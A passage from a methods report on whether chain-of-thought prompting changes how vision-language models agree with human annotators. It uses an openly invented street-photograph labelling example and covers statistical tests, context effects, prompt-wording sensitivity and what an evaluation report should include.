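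Comparing several sizes of one model family tests the effect of size better than comparing models from different developers, although the sizes may still differ in their encoders or training. The office could run three sizes of a hybrid model on the same photographs, with thinking on and off, and compare how much thinking changes agreement at each size. If thinking adds 12 matches with the majority for the largest model and removes 9 for the smallest, the two changes differ by 21 photographs. The office would need to check that this difference is larger than chance would produce before attributing it to size.

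## How the effect depends on the image and its context

A small average change can hide larger changes in opposite directions. Suppose the city office compares its direct and CoT prompts on all 300 street photographs, using its annotators' majority label as the standard. CoT corrects 36 of the direct prompt's errors but introduces 30 new ones, for a net gain of six photographs, or 2 percentage points. The office had sorted the photographs into cluttered and plain scenes before running either prompt, and the results for the two groups are very different.

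| | Photographs | Corrected | Spoiled | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluttered scenes | 100 | 28 | 8 | +20 points |
| Plain scenes | 200 | 8 | 22 | −7 points |
| All | 300 | 36 | 30 | +2 points |

If the pattern is real, the office could use CoT only for cluttered scenes and gain agreement on 20 photographs instead of six, even though the choice of prompt makes little difference to the total.

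### McNemar's test

McNemar's test checks whether the difference between corrected and spoiled labels could be chance. It ignores every photograph on which both prompts match the majority or both miss it. If neither prompt is better overall, each remaining photograph is as likely to be a correction as a spoiled label. With *b* corrected and *c* spoiled labels, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(36-30)^2}{36+30} \approx 0.55.$$

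When two prompts are equally good, chance gives a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time but gives 0.55 or more nearly half the time, so the total of 0.55 is no evidence of a net effect. The same formula gives 11.1 for the cluttered scenes and 6.5 for the plain ones, so both changes are larger than chance would usually produce. When fewer than about 25 labels change, an exact version of the test is safer than this approximation.

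Of the 300 labels, 66 changed, so a low value doesn't mean that the prompt had no effect on individual labels. But some of those changes may have nothing to do with CoT. If the model's answers vary randomly between runs, running the direct prompt twice will also correct some labels and spoil others. The office needs that second run to know how many changes to expect without a new prompt. The test also assumes that the photographs are independent, an assumption that ten pictures of one street would violate.

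### Choosing the groups before seeing the results

The test results for the two groups are valid only because the office sorted the photographs before looking at the results. If it had searched afterwards for a feature that separated good changes from bad ones, it would probably have found one by luck. With 20 independent features that make no real difference, the chance that at least one passes a 5% test is 64%.

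Grouping photographs by whether the direct prompt labelled them correctly is even worse. CoT can raise accuracy but not lower it on the photographs that the direct prompt got wrong, so it will seem to help with "difficult" images even if it only adds noise.

Some datasets already divide their images into groups, such as the photographs and synthetic scenes in Mushkani's Montreal benchmark. If the data has no such groups, the office can look for a pattern in half of its photographs and test it on the other half.

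### Corrected and spoiled answers in practice

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports results for CoT on questions about where objects are in photographs. With CoT, Qwen2-VL-2B corrected 65.3% of its errors and changed 18.2% of its correct answers to wrong ones, which raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 75.2%. Gemma-3-4b corrected 35.6% of its errors but changed 44.0% of its correct answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 52.7% to 46.4%. Its accuracy fell more on vertical relations, from 55.9% to 38.5%.

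If *A* is the accuracy under the direct prompt, *c* the share of errors corrected and *s* the share of correct answers spoiled, the new accuracy is

$$A' = A(1-s) + (1-A)\,c.$$

The same rates of correcting and spoiling labels can therefore help a weak model and harm a strong one. If the office's direct prompt already matched the majority on 240 photographs, Qwen2-VL-2B's rates would mean about 39 labels corrected and about 44 spoiled.

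These spatial questions have factual answers, whereas *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) used human ratings to test how well models predict the emotions that images evoke. Three thinking models, Gemini-3-Pro, Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, did much better than their predecessors on two older picture collections, IAPS and NAPS, but worse on a third, LAI-GAI. The paper suggests that reasoning may help with the ambiguous, context-dependent pictures in the older collections. That would fit the office's invented result for cluttered scenes, but the evidence is weak because the paper compares different models, not one model with thinking on and off, and because LAI-GAI also gives clearer definitions of the emotions.

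### Four things called context

Researchers use "context" for at least four things that can change a label:

- the surroundings within the image, such as the closed shutter beside the bench;
- additional images, such as a second view of the street;
- accompanying text, such as a caption or a planning note;
- the instruction, which tells the model what to judge and what to ignore.

A finding about one of these may not apply to the others. Example images in a few-shot prompt are also additional images, but they have labels.

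### Surroundings within the image

With optical illusions, researchers can remove the surroundings without changing the objects to be judged. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal because large circles surround one and small circles the other. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 27 such illusions in *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* They also altered the figures to reverse the correct answer, for example by making the two central circles different sizes. They then removed the surrounding shapes. A model got credit only if it correctly answered both a question and its opposite, such as "Are they the same?" and "Are they different?"

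| Model | Classic illusion | Altered illusion | Altered, surroundings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 4.5% | 52.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.9% | 27.6% | 49.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.5% | 50.7% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.5% | 32.7% | 28.8% |

GPT-5 seems to have recognised the illusion and given the well-known answer even when the figure had been altered to make that answer wrong. The surrounding shapes lowered its score on the altered figures by 48 points but made little difference to Qwen3-VL-8B's score. The scores measure physical accuracy, so a model that made the same mistakes as people on the classic illusions would lose marks.

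A model may have learned similar associations about streets, even though streets have no famous trick answers. If it associates shutters with neglect, removing the shutter from the photograph of the side street could change the label the model assigns, and the size of that change could differ between models.

### Additional images in *AppCon-Bench*

Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues tested the effect of showing extra images alongside the ones to be judged. They rendered single objects on a wooden surface, using 135 materials, ten shapes and six kinds of lighting, and built 3,000 trials across five tasks. The 420 human participants, 84 per task, gave seven responses per trial, or 21,000 in all. Each of the 12 VLMs also answered every trial seven times.

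In one task, people and models saw a reference object and two candidates, and chose the candidate made of the same material. The candidates differed from the reference in either shape or lighting. Another task used the same references and candidates but added more images as context. The table shows accuracy for people and five of the models, and each model's kappa with people.

| | Accuracy without context images | Accuracy with them | Kappa without | Kappa with |
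|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2% | 77.3% | – | – |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.0% | 74.5% | 0.461 | 0.399 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 75.7% | 65.4% | 0.430 | 0.280 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.2% | 64.4% | 0.393 | 0.248 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 63.4% | 66.9% | 0.199 | 0.284 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 56.8% | 62.0% | 0.128 | 0.205 |

Accuracy fell for nine of the 12 models, and by an average of 3.5 points across all 12. The paper calls the overall change slight, which is fair for Qwen3.8-27B but not for Gemma-4-31B, which lost ten points. The smaller Gemma model improved with the same images, so the direction of the effect varied even within one model family. Human accuracy fell by 2.9 points, but different people did the two tasks, so part of that drop may be due to differences between the groups.

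How Qwen3.8-27B compared with people also depended on the type of scene. Without context images, the model was slightly more accurate than people when the lighting changed (79.9% against 77.3%) but clearly less accurate when the shape changed (74.1% against 83.1%). The same pattern held with context images.

Adding candidates made the task harder for both people and models. Guessing succeeds less often with three candidates than with two, so the researchers corrected accuracy for chance, as kappa does for agreement. Corrected accuracy fell from 0.550 to 0.465 for people and from 0.491 to 0.392 for Qwen3.8-27B. In a separate task with six candidates, of which up to two were correct, most models chose too many in 40–50% of trials, compared with 30% for people.

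### Whether context images help with hard cases

Jimenez-Navarro and colleagues conclude that models use the context images successfully, because accuracy rose on the hardest 20% of trials, especially for smaller models. But they chose each model's hardest trials by its score without context images, so accuracy on those trials would probably rise even if the images were useless.

The reason is regression to the mean, the same effect of luck that can make the models with the highest direct-prompt scores appear to lose from CoT. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of answering correctly on every trial, so no trial is harder than another. Over seven runs per trial, the lowest-scoring fifth of trials would average about 35%. If the model repeated the task, those same trials would average about 60%. That would look like a 25-point gain on hard cases, even without any context images.

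The effect should be strongest for models close to guessing, because a low score is then weak evidence that the trial is hard. This could explain why smaller models appeared to gain most. The totals are also evidence against a general benefit. If Gemma-4-31B had gained 20 points on its hardest fifth of trials, it would have had to lose about 18 points on the rest to lose ten overall.

The images may still have helped on some hard trials. The gains were larger when the shape changed than when the lighting did, which regression to the mean alone doesn't obviously explain. A better test would select the trials that people found hardest, so that a model's own bad luck wouldn't affect which trials were chosen. The data for this exist, because the researchers had already ranked the trials by human accuracy for another analysis.

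### Pictures beside a word

An additional image can also affect a judgement that isn't about the image. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked five VLMs to rate, from 1 to 7, how easily a word brings a mental image to mind, and compared the answers with published human ratings of 2,108 words. The models rated each word with no image, with an uninformative image, or with a picture from an image search for the word. The table gives the root mean square error, which measures the typical distance from the human rating, so lower is better. Low-imagery words are those people rated below 4.

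| Model | Low-imagery words, no picture | With picture | High-imagery words, no picture | With picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.66 | 2.67 | 1.09 | 1.18 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.59 | 1.93 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 2.03 | 3.07 | 1.16 | 1.06 |
| Pixtral 12B | 2.68 | 2.67 | 1.03 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.64 | 2.34 | 1.11 | 1.01 |

Across all words, pictures increased every model's error. They generally raised ratings, as if having a picture of something showed that the word was easy to picture. In a parallel test of how concrete words are, pictures from the same source reduced overall error for four of the five models but increased error on abstract words for three.

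The result also depends on how agreement is measured. With pictures, Qwen2.5-VL's imagery ratings moved further from the human values, but its ranking of the words improved, with the rank correlation rising from 0.36 to 0.58. Calibrating the model against some human ratings might correct its use of the scale.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether pictures mislead people in the same way by having 50 people rate 500 of the words beside either a blank image or a picture. With a picture, people's ratings rose too, but their error barely changed (1.15 to 1.20), while the models' errors rose by 0.2 to 0.7. When the picture was unrelated to the word, people's ratings rose by only 0.05 on average, and the models' rose by 0.30 to 1.65.

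### Misleading text beside an image

Text can also lead a model to give a label that doesn't match the image. *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used 499 pictures of unusual scenes and 499 ordinary photographs. For each unusual scene, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a question and a false sentence describing what one would normally expect. For example, one picture shows someone putting salt in coffee, and the false sentence mentions sugar. Lai and Huang scored answers against what the picture shows.

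The last of the four set-ups tested on the unusual scenes used two calls. In the first, the model described the picture without seeing the false sentence. The second call received the description and the sentence, and gave the answer.

| Model | Picture only | With false sentence | False sentence and CoT | Description first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 26.3% | 7.9% | 48.1% | 84.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.3% | 66.7% | 46.2% | 86.4% |
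| Qwen3-VL-235B Thinking | 35.7% | 41.7% | 55.1% | 80.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8.6% | 52.3% | 65.1% | 79.9% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 36.1% | 49.3% | 39.5% | 58.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B Instruct | 56.2% | 77.8% | 55.5% | 68.0% |

Chain-of-thought prompting, which had the models compare the picture and the sentence step by step, helped three of the six models and harmed the other three. Having the models describe the picture first helped five of the six.

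Five models did better with a false sentence than with no sentence. The wording of the prompts probably explains much of this. Many of the questions are about what is usual, such as which utensil people typically use for soup. "Spoon" is a reasonable answer, but the answer key lists "fork" because the picture shows one. Only the prompt with the sentence included an instruction to trust the picture in a conflict, which made it clearer that the question was about the picture. The scores therefore partly measure how a model interprets the question, and GPT-5.1's 7.9% doesn't show that it failed to see what was in the pictures.

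The source of the text also mattered. When GPT-4o wrote the false sentences for 100 of the unusual scenes, GPT-5.1 scored 68.0%. Weaker versions of the original false sentences also raised its score above the picture-only level, to between 39% and 48%. Testing a single set of misleading captions is therefore not enough to establish how easily text misleads a model.

*On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought Consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (2026) reports that a correct caption raised accuracy substantially while a dummy caption changed it little, so the gain came from the caption's content and not simply from adding text.

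A chain of thought is also text beside an image, but the model writes it. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* tested models on pairs of images with opposite correct answers. The test kept a model's written reasoning, removed its conclusion and swapped the image. On a scale where 100 means the answer always follows the image, the swap had an effect of only 2.0 to 8.9 points across seven models, compared with up to 76.5 under a direct prompt. Once these models had written about one image, they mostly answered from the text. Results from frontier closed models show that this is avoidable.

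### Figures with two readings

Accompanying text should matter most when an image supports more than one label. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) tested this with the duck-rabbit, a drawing that people can see as either animal, and with 50 new figures that change from one animal to the other when rotated. The new figures reduce the risk that a model has memorised the answer.

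The researchers added hints such as "It starts with 'r'" to the question. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, these raised the probability of the hinted animal to between 0.23 and 0.43 on the ambiguous figures, but it stayed between 0.03 and 0.05 on clear drawings of the other animal. In SmolVLM, even the strongest hint changed the probability of "rabbit" by less than 0.01. Some hints may have changed the choice of word more than the interpretation of the picture, since the hint "d" led to answers such as "deer" and "dog" on drawings that showed only a rabbit.

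Most models named only one of the two animals, and asking them to describe the image step by step did not generally change this. CoT therefore can't be relied on to reveal that an image has two readings. Telling LLaVA-1.5-7B and LLaVA-1.5-13B that there were two animals raised the share of answers naming more than one to between 37% and 56%.

All nine models in this test are small and fairly old, and the comparison with people comes from earlier studies. Still, a street that annotators disagree about is more like an ambiguous figure than a clear one. A note that residents have complained about the street might change the label for the side street with the closed shutter but not the label for a bright square with a fountain.

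### Instructions about what to ignore

One possible remedy for misleading context is to tell the model to ignore it. Jiang and colleagues warned Qwen2.5-VL that the picture might be irrelevant and asked it to rate only the word. This reduced the average error on low-imagery words by 0.37 points on the seven-point scale, but increased it by 0.24 points on the five-point scale for concrete words, where the pictures had been useful.

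They also tried four other wordings. On low-imagery words, the five wordings ranged from reducing the error by 0.39 to increasing it by 0.17, and only two clearly helped. On concrete words, all five increased the error. The results for low-imagery words don't support the paper's claim that the gains are robust to wording.

Sun and colleagues found an even sharper trade-off when they told models to ignore prior knowledge and compare the shapes carefully. On illusions of size, GPT-5's accuracy rose by 64 points on the altered figures and fell by 84 on the classic ones, an overall drop of about ten points when the two groups are weighted equally. Sun and colleagues interpret this as a switch from memory to visual analysis. However, the correct answer is "same" on the classic figures and "different" on the altered ones, so merely lowering GPT-5's threshold for answering "different" would produce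 much the same result. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which started from much lower scores, improved on both groups with the same instruction, by 26 points on the classic figures and 13 on the altered ones.

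## Comparing prompts and reporting sensitivity to them

In Jiang and colleagues' test of pictures beside words, rephrasing a single warning turned a benefit into a harm. A result from one CoT prompt may depend just as much on its phrasing. To learn how reasoning affects its street labels, the city office has to compare several wordings of each strategy while keeping everything else the same.

### Before any model runs

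The office first decides how to measure agreement with the human annotators. It averages a model's kappa with each of the three annotators, and can compare the result with the average kappa between pairs of annotators. Next it decides how to extract the model's labels. One script reads the label from the last line of every reply, and someone checks a sample by hand.

The office then writes five direct wordings and makes a CoT version of each by changing only the part about reasoning, which gives five matched pairs. If it also tests few-shot prompts, it needs several sets of examples as well as several wordings.

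A language model can help with the paraphrasing. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5-Turbo to generate about 5,000 instructions for text tasks. Human reviewers judged 84% to 90% of them correct, depending on the benchmark, and removing the faulty ones barely changed how models ranked. Perceptual questions can't be paraphrased as freely. "Safe" and "beautiful" don't mean "welcoming", so the office should keep "welcoming" and its definition in every version.

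It is hard to tell in advance which wording will work. In *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models*, Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues (2025) collected 11,469 factual questions with nine rewordings each. They tested several ways to predict whether a model would answer a given version correctly, but none worked well. When LLaMA 3.1 made the predictions on trivia questions, fewer than half of the versions it expected to be answered correctly were.

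Finally, the office uses 100 of its 300 photographs to fix faulty prompts and choose examples and wording. It uses the other 200 only for the final test.

### Running the models

The office tests both models with the same wordings on the same 200 photographs. If each model had its own wordings, the office couldn't tell whether a difference in results came from the models or the wordings. Two models, two strategies, five wordings per strategy and three runs of each wording produce 12,000 replies.

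Repeated runs show how much the answers vary by chance. If a model had an 80% chance of matching the majority label on every photograph, its accuracy over 200 photographs would typically vary by 2.8 percentage points between runs, and the average of three runs by 1.6. The office should calculate kappa for each run and average the results, because a majority vote over the runs would test a different labelling method.

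Scores for individual photographs need more runs. *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity* (2026) ran one image 5,000 times and found that average ratings became stable at about 50 runs. The office would need a similar number of runs to identify streets where the model's answers vary between runs, but not to compare average kappas.

The office also counts refusals, cut-off replies and replies with no single label, separately for each model and wording. Long few-shot prompts can cause such failures too. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, a 2026 study of news classification, links Llama 3.3 70B's trouble with the answer format to the prompt's growing length. For the main result, the office can treat an unusable reply as a third label that no annotator gives, so it always counts as a disagreement. Repeating the calculation without the photographs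 that received unusable replies shows how much this choice changes the result.

### A confidence interval for the difference

The 200 photographs are a sample of the streets the office cares about, and another sample would give somewhat different kappas. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in any evaluation this way, as draws from a larger unseen set. Resampling the photographs, a method called the bootstrap, gives an interval for the difference between two prompts:

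1. Draw 200 photographs at random from the 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. For each photograph drawn, take the human labels and the model's labels under both prompts.
3. Calculate kappa for each prompt on this new set and subtract one from the other.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times, sort the differences, and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval.

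Both prompts must use the same drawn photographs. A street that is hard to judge under one prompt is often hard under the other, and subtraction removes much of this shared variation. If *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard errors of the two kappas and *r* is the correlation between them, the standard error of the difference is

$$s_d = \sqrt{s_1^2 + s_2^2 - 2\,r\,s_1 s_2}.$$

Suppose the two kappas each have a standard error of 0.07 and their estimates have a correlation of 0.8. The interval then extends about 0.09 either side of the difference. If the office ignored the pairing, it would extend 0.19. In its summary of Miller's paper, Anthropic also recommends analysing paired differences. McNemar's test uses the same pairing, but it only tests whether the change of prompt corrects as many labels as it spoils, while the bootstrap also shows how large the change in kappa might be.

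If the set contains several pictures of one street, the office should resample whole streets instead of single photographs. It should also treat the interval's width as a minimum. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual formulas for error bars work with thousands of items but not with small, specialised sets. Resampling doesn't fully solve this problem, because only about 40 of the 200 streets are unwelcoming and kappa depends heavily on them.

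The number of items needed also varies by model. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) reports resampling results from five studies in which multimodal models stood in for human participants. Samples of 100 evaluations reproduced 93.4% of the orderings found in the full data, and samples of 300 reproduced 96.7%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemma 3 27B needed many more evaluations than the others. These percentages compare each model with its own full results, so they measure stability, not agreement with people.

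### Two models and five wordings

Suppose the office gets these kappas on its test photographs, averaged over annotators and runs:

| Wording | Model A, direct | Model A, CoT | Model B, direct | Model B, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
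| Mean | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.38 |

On average, CoT lowers model A's kappa by 0.02 and raises model B's by 0.06. The prompt-by-model interaction is the difference between these two effects:

$$(0.38 - 0.32) - (0.42 - 0.44) = 0.06 - (-0.02) = 0.08.$$

Comparing only the best wordings changes the result for model A. Its best CoT wording scores 0.50 and its best direct wording 0.47, so CoT appears to help by 0.03. For model B the gain is still 0.06, so the apparent interaction shrinks to 0.03.

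Comparing each strategy's best score favours the strategy whose scores vary more. Model A's CoT scores have a standard deviation of 0.047 across wordings, compared with 0.021 for its direct scores. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best of five would on average be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. That alone would give CoT an advantage of 0.03. Wording 3 may still be a good prompt, but the office would need to test it on photographs it didn't use to choose the wording.

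Testing a single wording could mislead the office in other ways. If it tested only wording 3, it might conclude that CoT helps both models. With only wording 4, it might conclude that model B agrees with people more than model A does under CoT, although model A is ahead on the other four wordings.

The matched pairs show how consistent each effect is across wordings. Model A's changes are −0.04, −0.04, +0.03, −0.05 and 0.00, while model B's are all between +0.04 and +0.07. If the five pairs were a random sample of possible wordings, the 95% interval would run from −0.06 to +0.02 for model A, from +0.04 to +0.08 for model B, and from +0.02 to +0.14 for the interaction. These intervals treat the photographs as fixed. The bootstrap resamples the photographs and treats the wordings as fixed, so its intervals can be wider or narrower. A claim about new photographs and new wordings has to allow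 for both kinds of variation, for example by resampling both, though five wordings are few for this.

The office also needs an interval for the interaction, because the two effects don't necessarily differ when model B's interval excludes zero and model A's includes it. To get this interval, the office calculates all four mean kappas on each set of photographs drawn and takes the difference between the two models' effects.

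Average kappas can also hide changes to individual labels. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) defines a score called PSS. For each item, it takes the share of prompt pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, and it averages these shares over all the photographs. Five wordings make ten pairs, so the share is 0.4 if one wording gives a street a different label from the other four, and 0.6 if the wordings split three to two.

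### Sixty-one prompts in *Promptception*

In *Promptception*, Ismithdeen, Khattak and Khan (2025) ran the broadest test of prompt wording on VLMs in this report. They tested 61 prompt types on ten models, eight open and two proprietary (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro). Two of the open models were tested on only one of the three multiple-choice benchmarks. The prompts varied in layout, length, spelling, answer format, assigned persona and request for reasoning, but none included worked examples. Scores are accuracy against an answer key.

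Minor changes in wording shifted accuracy by up to 15%, and the proprietary models were more sensitive than most of the open ones. Rephrasing only the answer-format instruction could shift the proprietary models' accuracy by up to that much. On MMMU-Pro, which has questions from 30 subjects, GPT-4o scored 52.7% when told to respond only with a letter and 66.2% when told to put the letter on the last line. The second prompt doesn't mention reasoning but leaves room for it, and an explicit request to think step by step gave almost the same score, 66.5%. Much of the apparent sensitivity to format may therefore be the effect of reasoning.

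The published scores also show that the effect of a prompt depends on the model. The table gives accuracy on MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions that require looking at a picture.

| Model | Asked for the letter directly | Letter on the last line | Four CoT wordings, lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.5% | 62.3% | 62.5–64.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51.5% | 63.1% | 60.9–63.0% |
| InternVL2.5-38B | 68.5% | 67.1% | 59.5–68.0% |
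| InternVL2.5-8B | 62.5% | 59.5% | 51.1–62.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 56.0% | 55.5% | 53.9–56.2% |

All four CoT wordings helped both proprietary models by at least nine points, so the gain doesn't depend on one particular wording. For InternVL2.5-8B, the apparent effect of CoT ranges from a loss of 11.4 points to a gain of 0.1, depending on the wording. The published CoT prompts have two alternative endings, one telling the model to give only the letter and the other to put the letter on the last line. A model that received the first and followed it could not write out its reasoning before answering, which could explain some of the results where CoT had little effect on open models.

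Sensitivity to prompts is not always a weakness, since a model's score can fall because it followed the prompt. The proprietary models' scores fell furthest when they followed an instruction to act as a careless student who makes frequent mistakes. GPT-4o dropped to 28.3% on MMStar and Gemini to 20.1%, while InternVL2.5-8B stayed at 62.1%. By contrast, InternVL2.5-1B lost 21.3 points when told to act as a politician because it often copied the answer placeholder instead of giving a letter.

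The conditions also differed slightly between models. Ismithdeen and colleagues removed the dollar sign from GPT-4o's prompts because the sign led to more refusals. They excluded GPT-4o's remaining refusals when calculating its accuracy, but counted other models' unusable replies as wrong.

### From one prompt to many

Concern about single prompts began with text models. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues found gaps of up to 76 accuracy points between the best and worst prompt formats, and proposed that evaluators report this spread. Mizrahi and colleagues then tested 20 language models on 39 tasks and called for multi-prompt evaluation as standard. On 15 of the 25 tasks for which they generated paraphrases, at least one pair of paraphrases produced largely opposite model rankings. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's average score by 28 points and raised a larger one's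 by 46. Some of this spread may come from strict answer matching, as Hua and colleagues found with other text benchmarks, and the models tested are now old. But Lior, Habba and colleagues (*ReliableEval*, 2025) still found substantial sensitivity in GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Running every prompt on every item multiplies the number of model runs. Chervyakov, Isaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures*, avoid this in MERA Multi, a benchmark of 18 tasks with images, audio and video. They wrote ten prompts for each dataset and spread them evenly over the items, so each item gets one prompt and the total score averages over all ten. In a later check, some prompts shifted scores significantly, so a benchmark that used only one of them could have given a different result.

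This design suits a leaderboard better than a comparison of strategies, because its average mixes prompts that ask for reasoning with prompts that don't. If the office spread ten prompts over its 200 test photographs, each prompt would get 20 photographs, of which only about four would be unwelcoming. It could instead spread its five matched pairs, giving each photograph one direct wording and its CoT version. That would preserve the pairing with a fifth as many model calls as running every pair on every photograph, but the kappas for single wordings would be too noisy to use.

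Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, fill in the missing combinations with a statistical model. Their method, PromptEval, estimates the chance that prompt *i* gets item *j* right as

$$P(Y_{ij} = 1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \beta_j)}},$$

where *θ*ᵢ describes how well the prompt works and *β*ⱼ how hard the item is. On MMLU, they accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 prompts for the cost of running two prompts in full. The extremes of the distribution needed more data than the middle.

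PromptEval may fit the office's task poorly. Its formula implies that a better prompt is better on every item, but a wording that makes a model flag more streets as unwelcoming will match people more often on unwelcoming streets and less often on welcoming ones. The office also couldn't calculate kappa from PromptEval's estimate of the share of correct answers.

No fixed number of wordings is always enough. Lior and colleagues propose a way to estimate the number from how much scores vary between prompts, and *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) uses a similar two-step method for repeated runs: run a first batch, measure the standard deviation *s*, then work out how many runs the desired precision requires. For a 95% interval that extends *E* either side of the mean, the usual approximation is

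$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96\,s}{E}\right)^2.$$

This calculation gives about 14 pairs of wordings for model A and four for model B, using the changes in the invented table, a target margin of ±0.02 and a small-sample correction. These estimates are rough because each is based on five pairs.

*SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a framework for evaluating software-engineering systems, recommends adding runs until the estimate is precise enough or the budget runs out. The office can add wordings in the same way, provided it stops when the interval is narrow enough and not when the result looks favourable. More wordings won't make up for too few photographs. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter, separates the variation due to prompts, items and raters so that an evaluator can see which to add.

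### One shared prompt or the best prompt for each model

Evaluators disagree about whether to compare models on the same prompt or to give each model the prompt that suits it best. A shared prompt keeps conditions equal and prevents anyone from tuning harder for a favoured model, but it can still favour some models. In *Promptception*, InternVL2.5-1B trailed GPT-4o on MMStar by 3.5 points with the simplest prompt (50.0% against 53.5%), but by 11.9 points when scores were averaged over all the prompts after removing the highest and lowest 10%.

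Usually, no single prompt suits every model. Maia Polo and colleagues found that no particular templates consistently worked best across 15 language models. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the best template was the same across models on only about 30% of datasets. Using one model's best prompt for all models would therefore give that model an advantage.

Mizrahi and colleagues recommend choosing the measure to suit the purpose. Developers describing a model in general should report its average performance across prompts, while someone building a particular application should use the best prompt and confirm the choice on new samples. *Evaluation is All You Need* puts more weight on stable performance and argues against leading with a model's peak score. Both positions are reasonable because the two comparisons support different claims.

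| Comparison | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Every model on the same set of wordings, averaged | How models or strategies compare under equal conditions |
| Best wording for each model, chosen on separate photographs | What a careful user can obtain with that amount of tuning |
| Best wording for each model, chosen on the test photographs | Neither, because luck inflates the scores |

A study of whether CoT affects two models differently needs the first comparison. The office only has to label its streets, so it can reasonably use the second to choose a model and prompt. It should then test the same number of candidate wordings for every model and choose among them using the same 100 photographs. Otherwise, one model may come out ahead only because more effort went into tuning its prompt.

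Mizrahi and colleagues also offer a combined score for evaluators who care about both peak and typical performance. It is the best score multiplied by one minus the gap between the best and average scores. For model A, the combined score is almost the same with CoT (0.460) as with direct prompts (0.456). The office would learn more from the average and best scores separately, since one is higher with direct prompts and the other with CoT.

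### What to report

Many evaluations omit even basic information about uncertainty. *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, a blog post, notes that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers ran any statistical test, and that published error bars often don't say what they represent. A report on a prompt comparison should include:

- the annotators, the question they answered, and their agreement with one another on the same measure as the models
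- exact model versions, thinking settings, sampling settings and token limits
- the full text of every wording, the example images, and the rule for extracting labels
- which images served for choosing prompts and which for testing
- the score for every model and wording, with the mean and range for each strategy
- the paired difference for each model and the interaction, with intervals and a note of what was resampled
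- the number of runs, the unusable replies under each prompt, and how they affected the scores

The following paragraph reports the invented results. The bootstrap intervals, human agreement and counts of unusable replies are also invented, because the table of kappas doesn't contain them.

> Three annotators labelled 300 street photographs "welcoming" or "unwelcoming". We used 100 photographs to check the prompts and tested two models on the other 200. Each model received five direct wordings and a matched CoT version of each, with three runs per wording. Scores are Cohen's kappas with individual annotators, averaged over annotators and runs. On the same 200 photographs, pairs of annotators had an average kappa of 0.49. Model A's mean kappa was 0.44 with direct prompts (range over wordings 0.42 to 0.47) and 0.42 with CoT (0.38 to 0.50), a change of −0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to +0.05). Model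 B's was 0.32 with direct prompts (0.30 to 0.35) and 0.38 with CoT (0.35 to 0.41), a change of +0.06 (+0.01 to +0.11). The two effects differed by 0.08 (−0.01 to +0.17), so the results suggest that CoT helps model B more than model A but do not establish it. We computed the intervals by resampling photographs, treating the wordings and annotators as fixed. We counted unusable replies as disagreements. They made up 1% of direct replies and 3% of CoT replies, and excluding them changed no mean by more than 0.01. Model A's highest score, 0.50, came from one CoT wording that we had not selected in advance, so we do not treat it as an estimate of that prompt's performance on new photographs.
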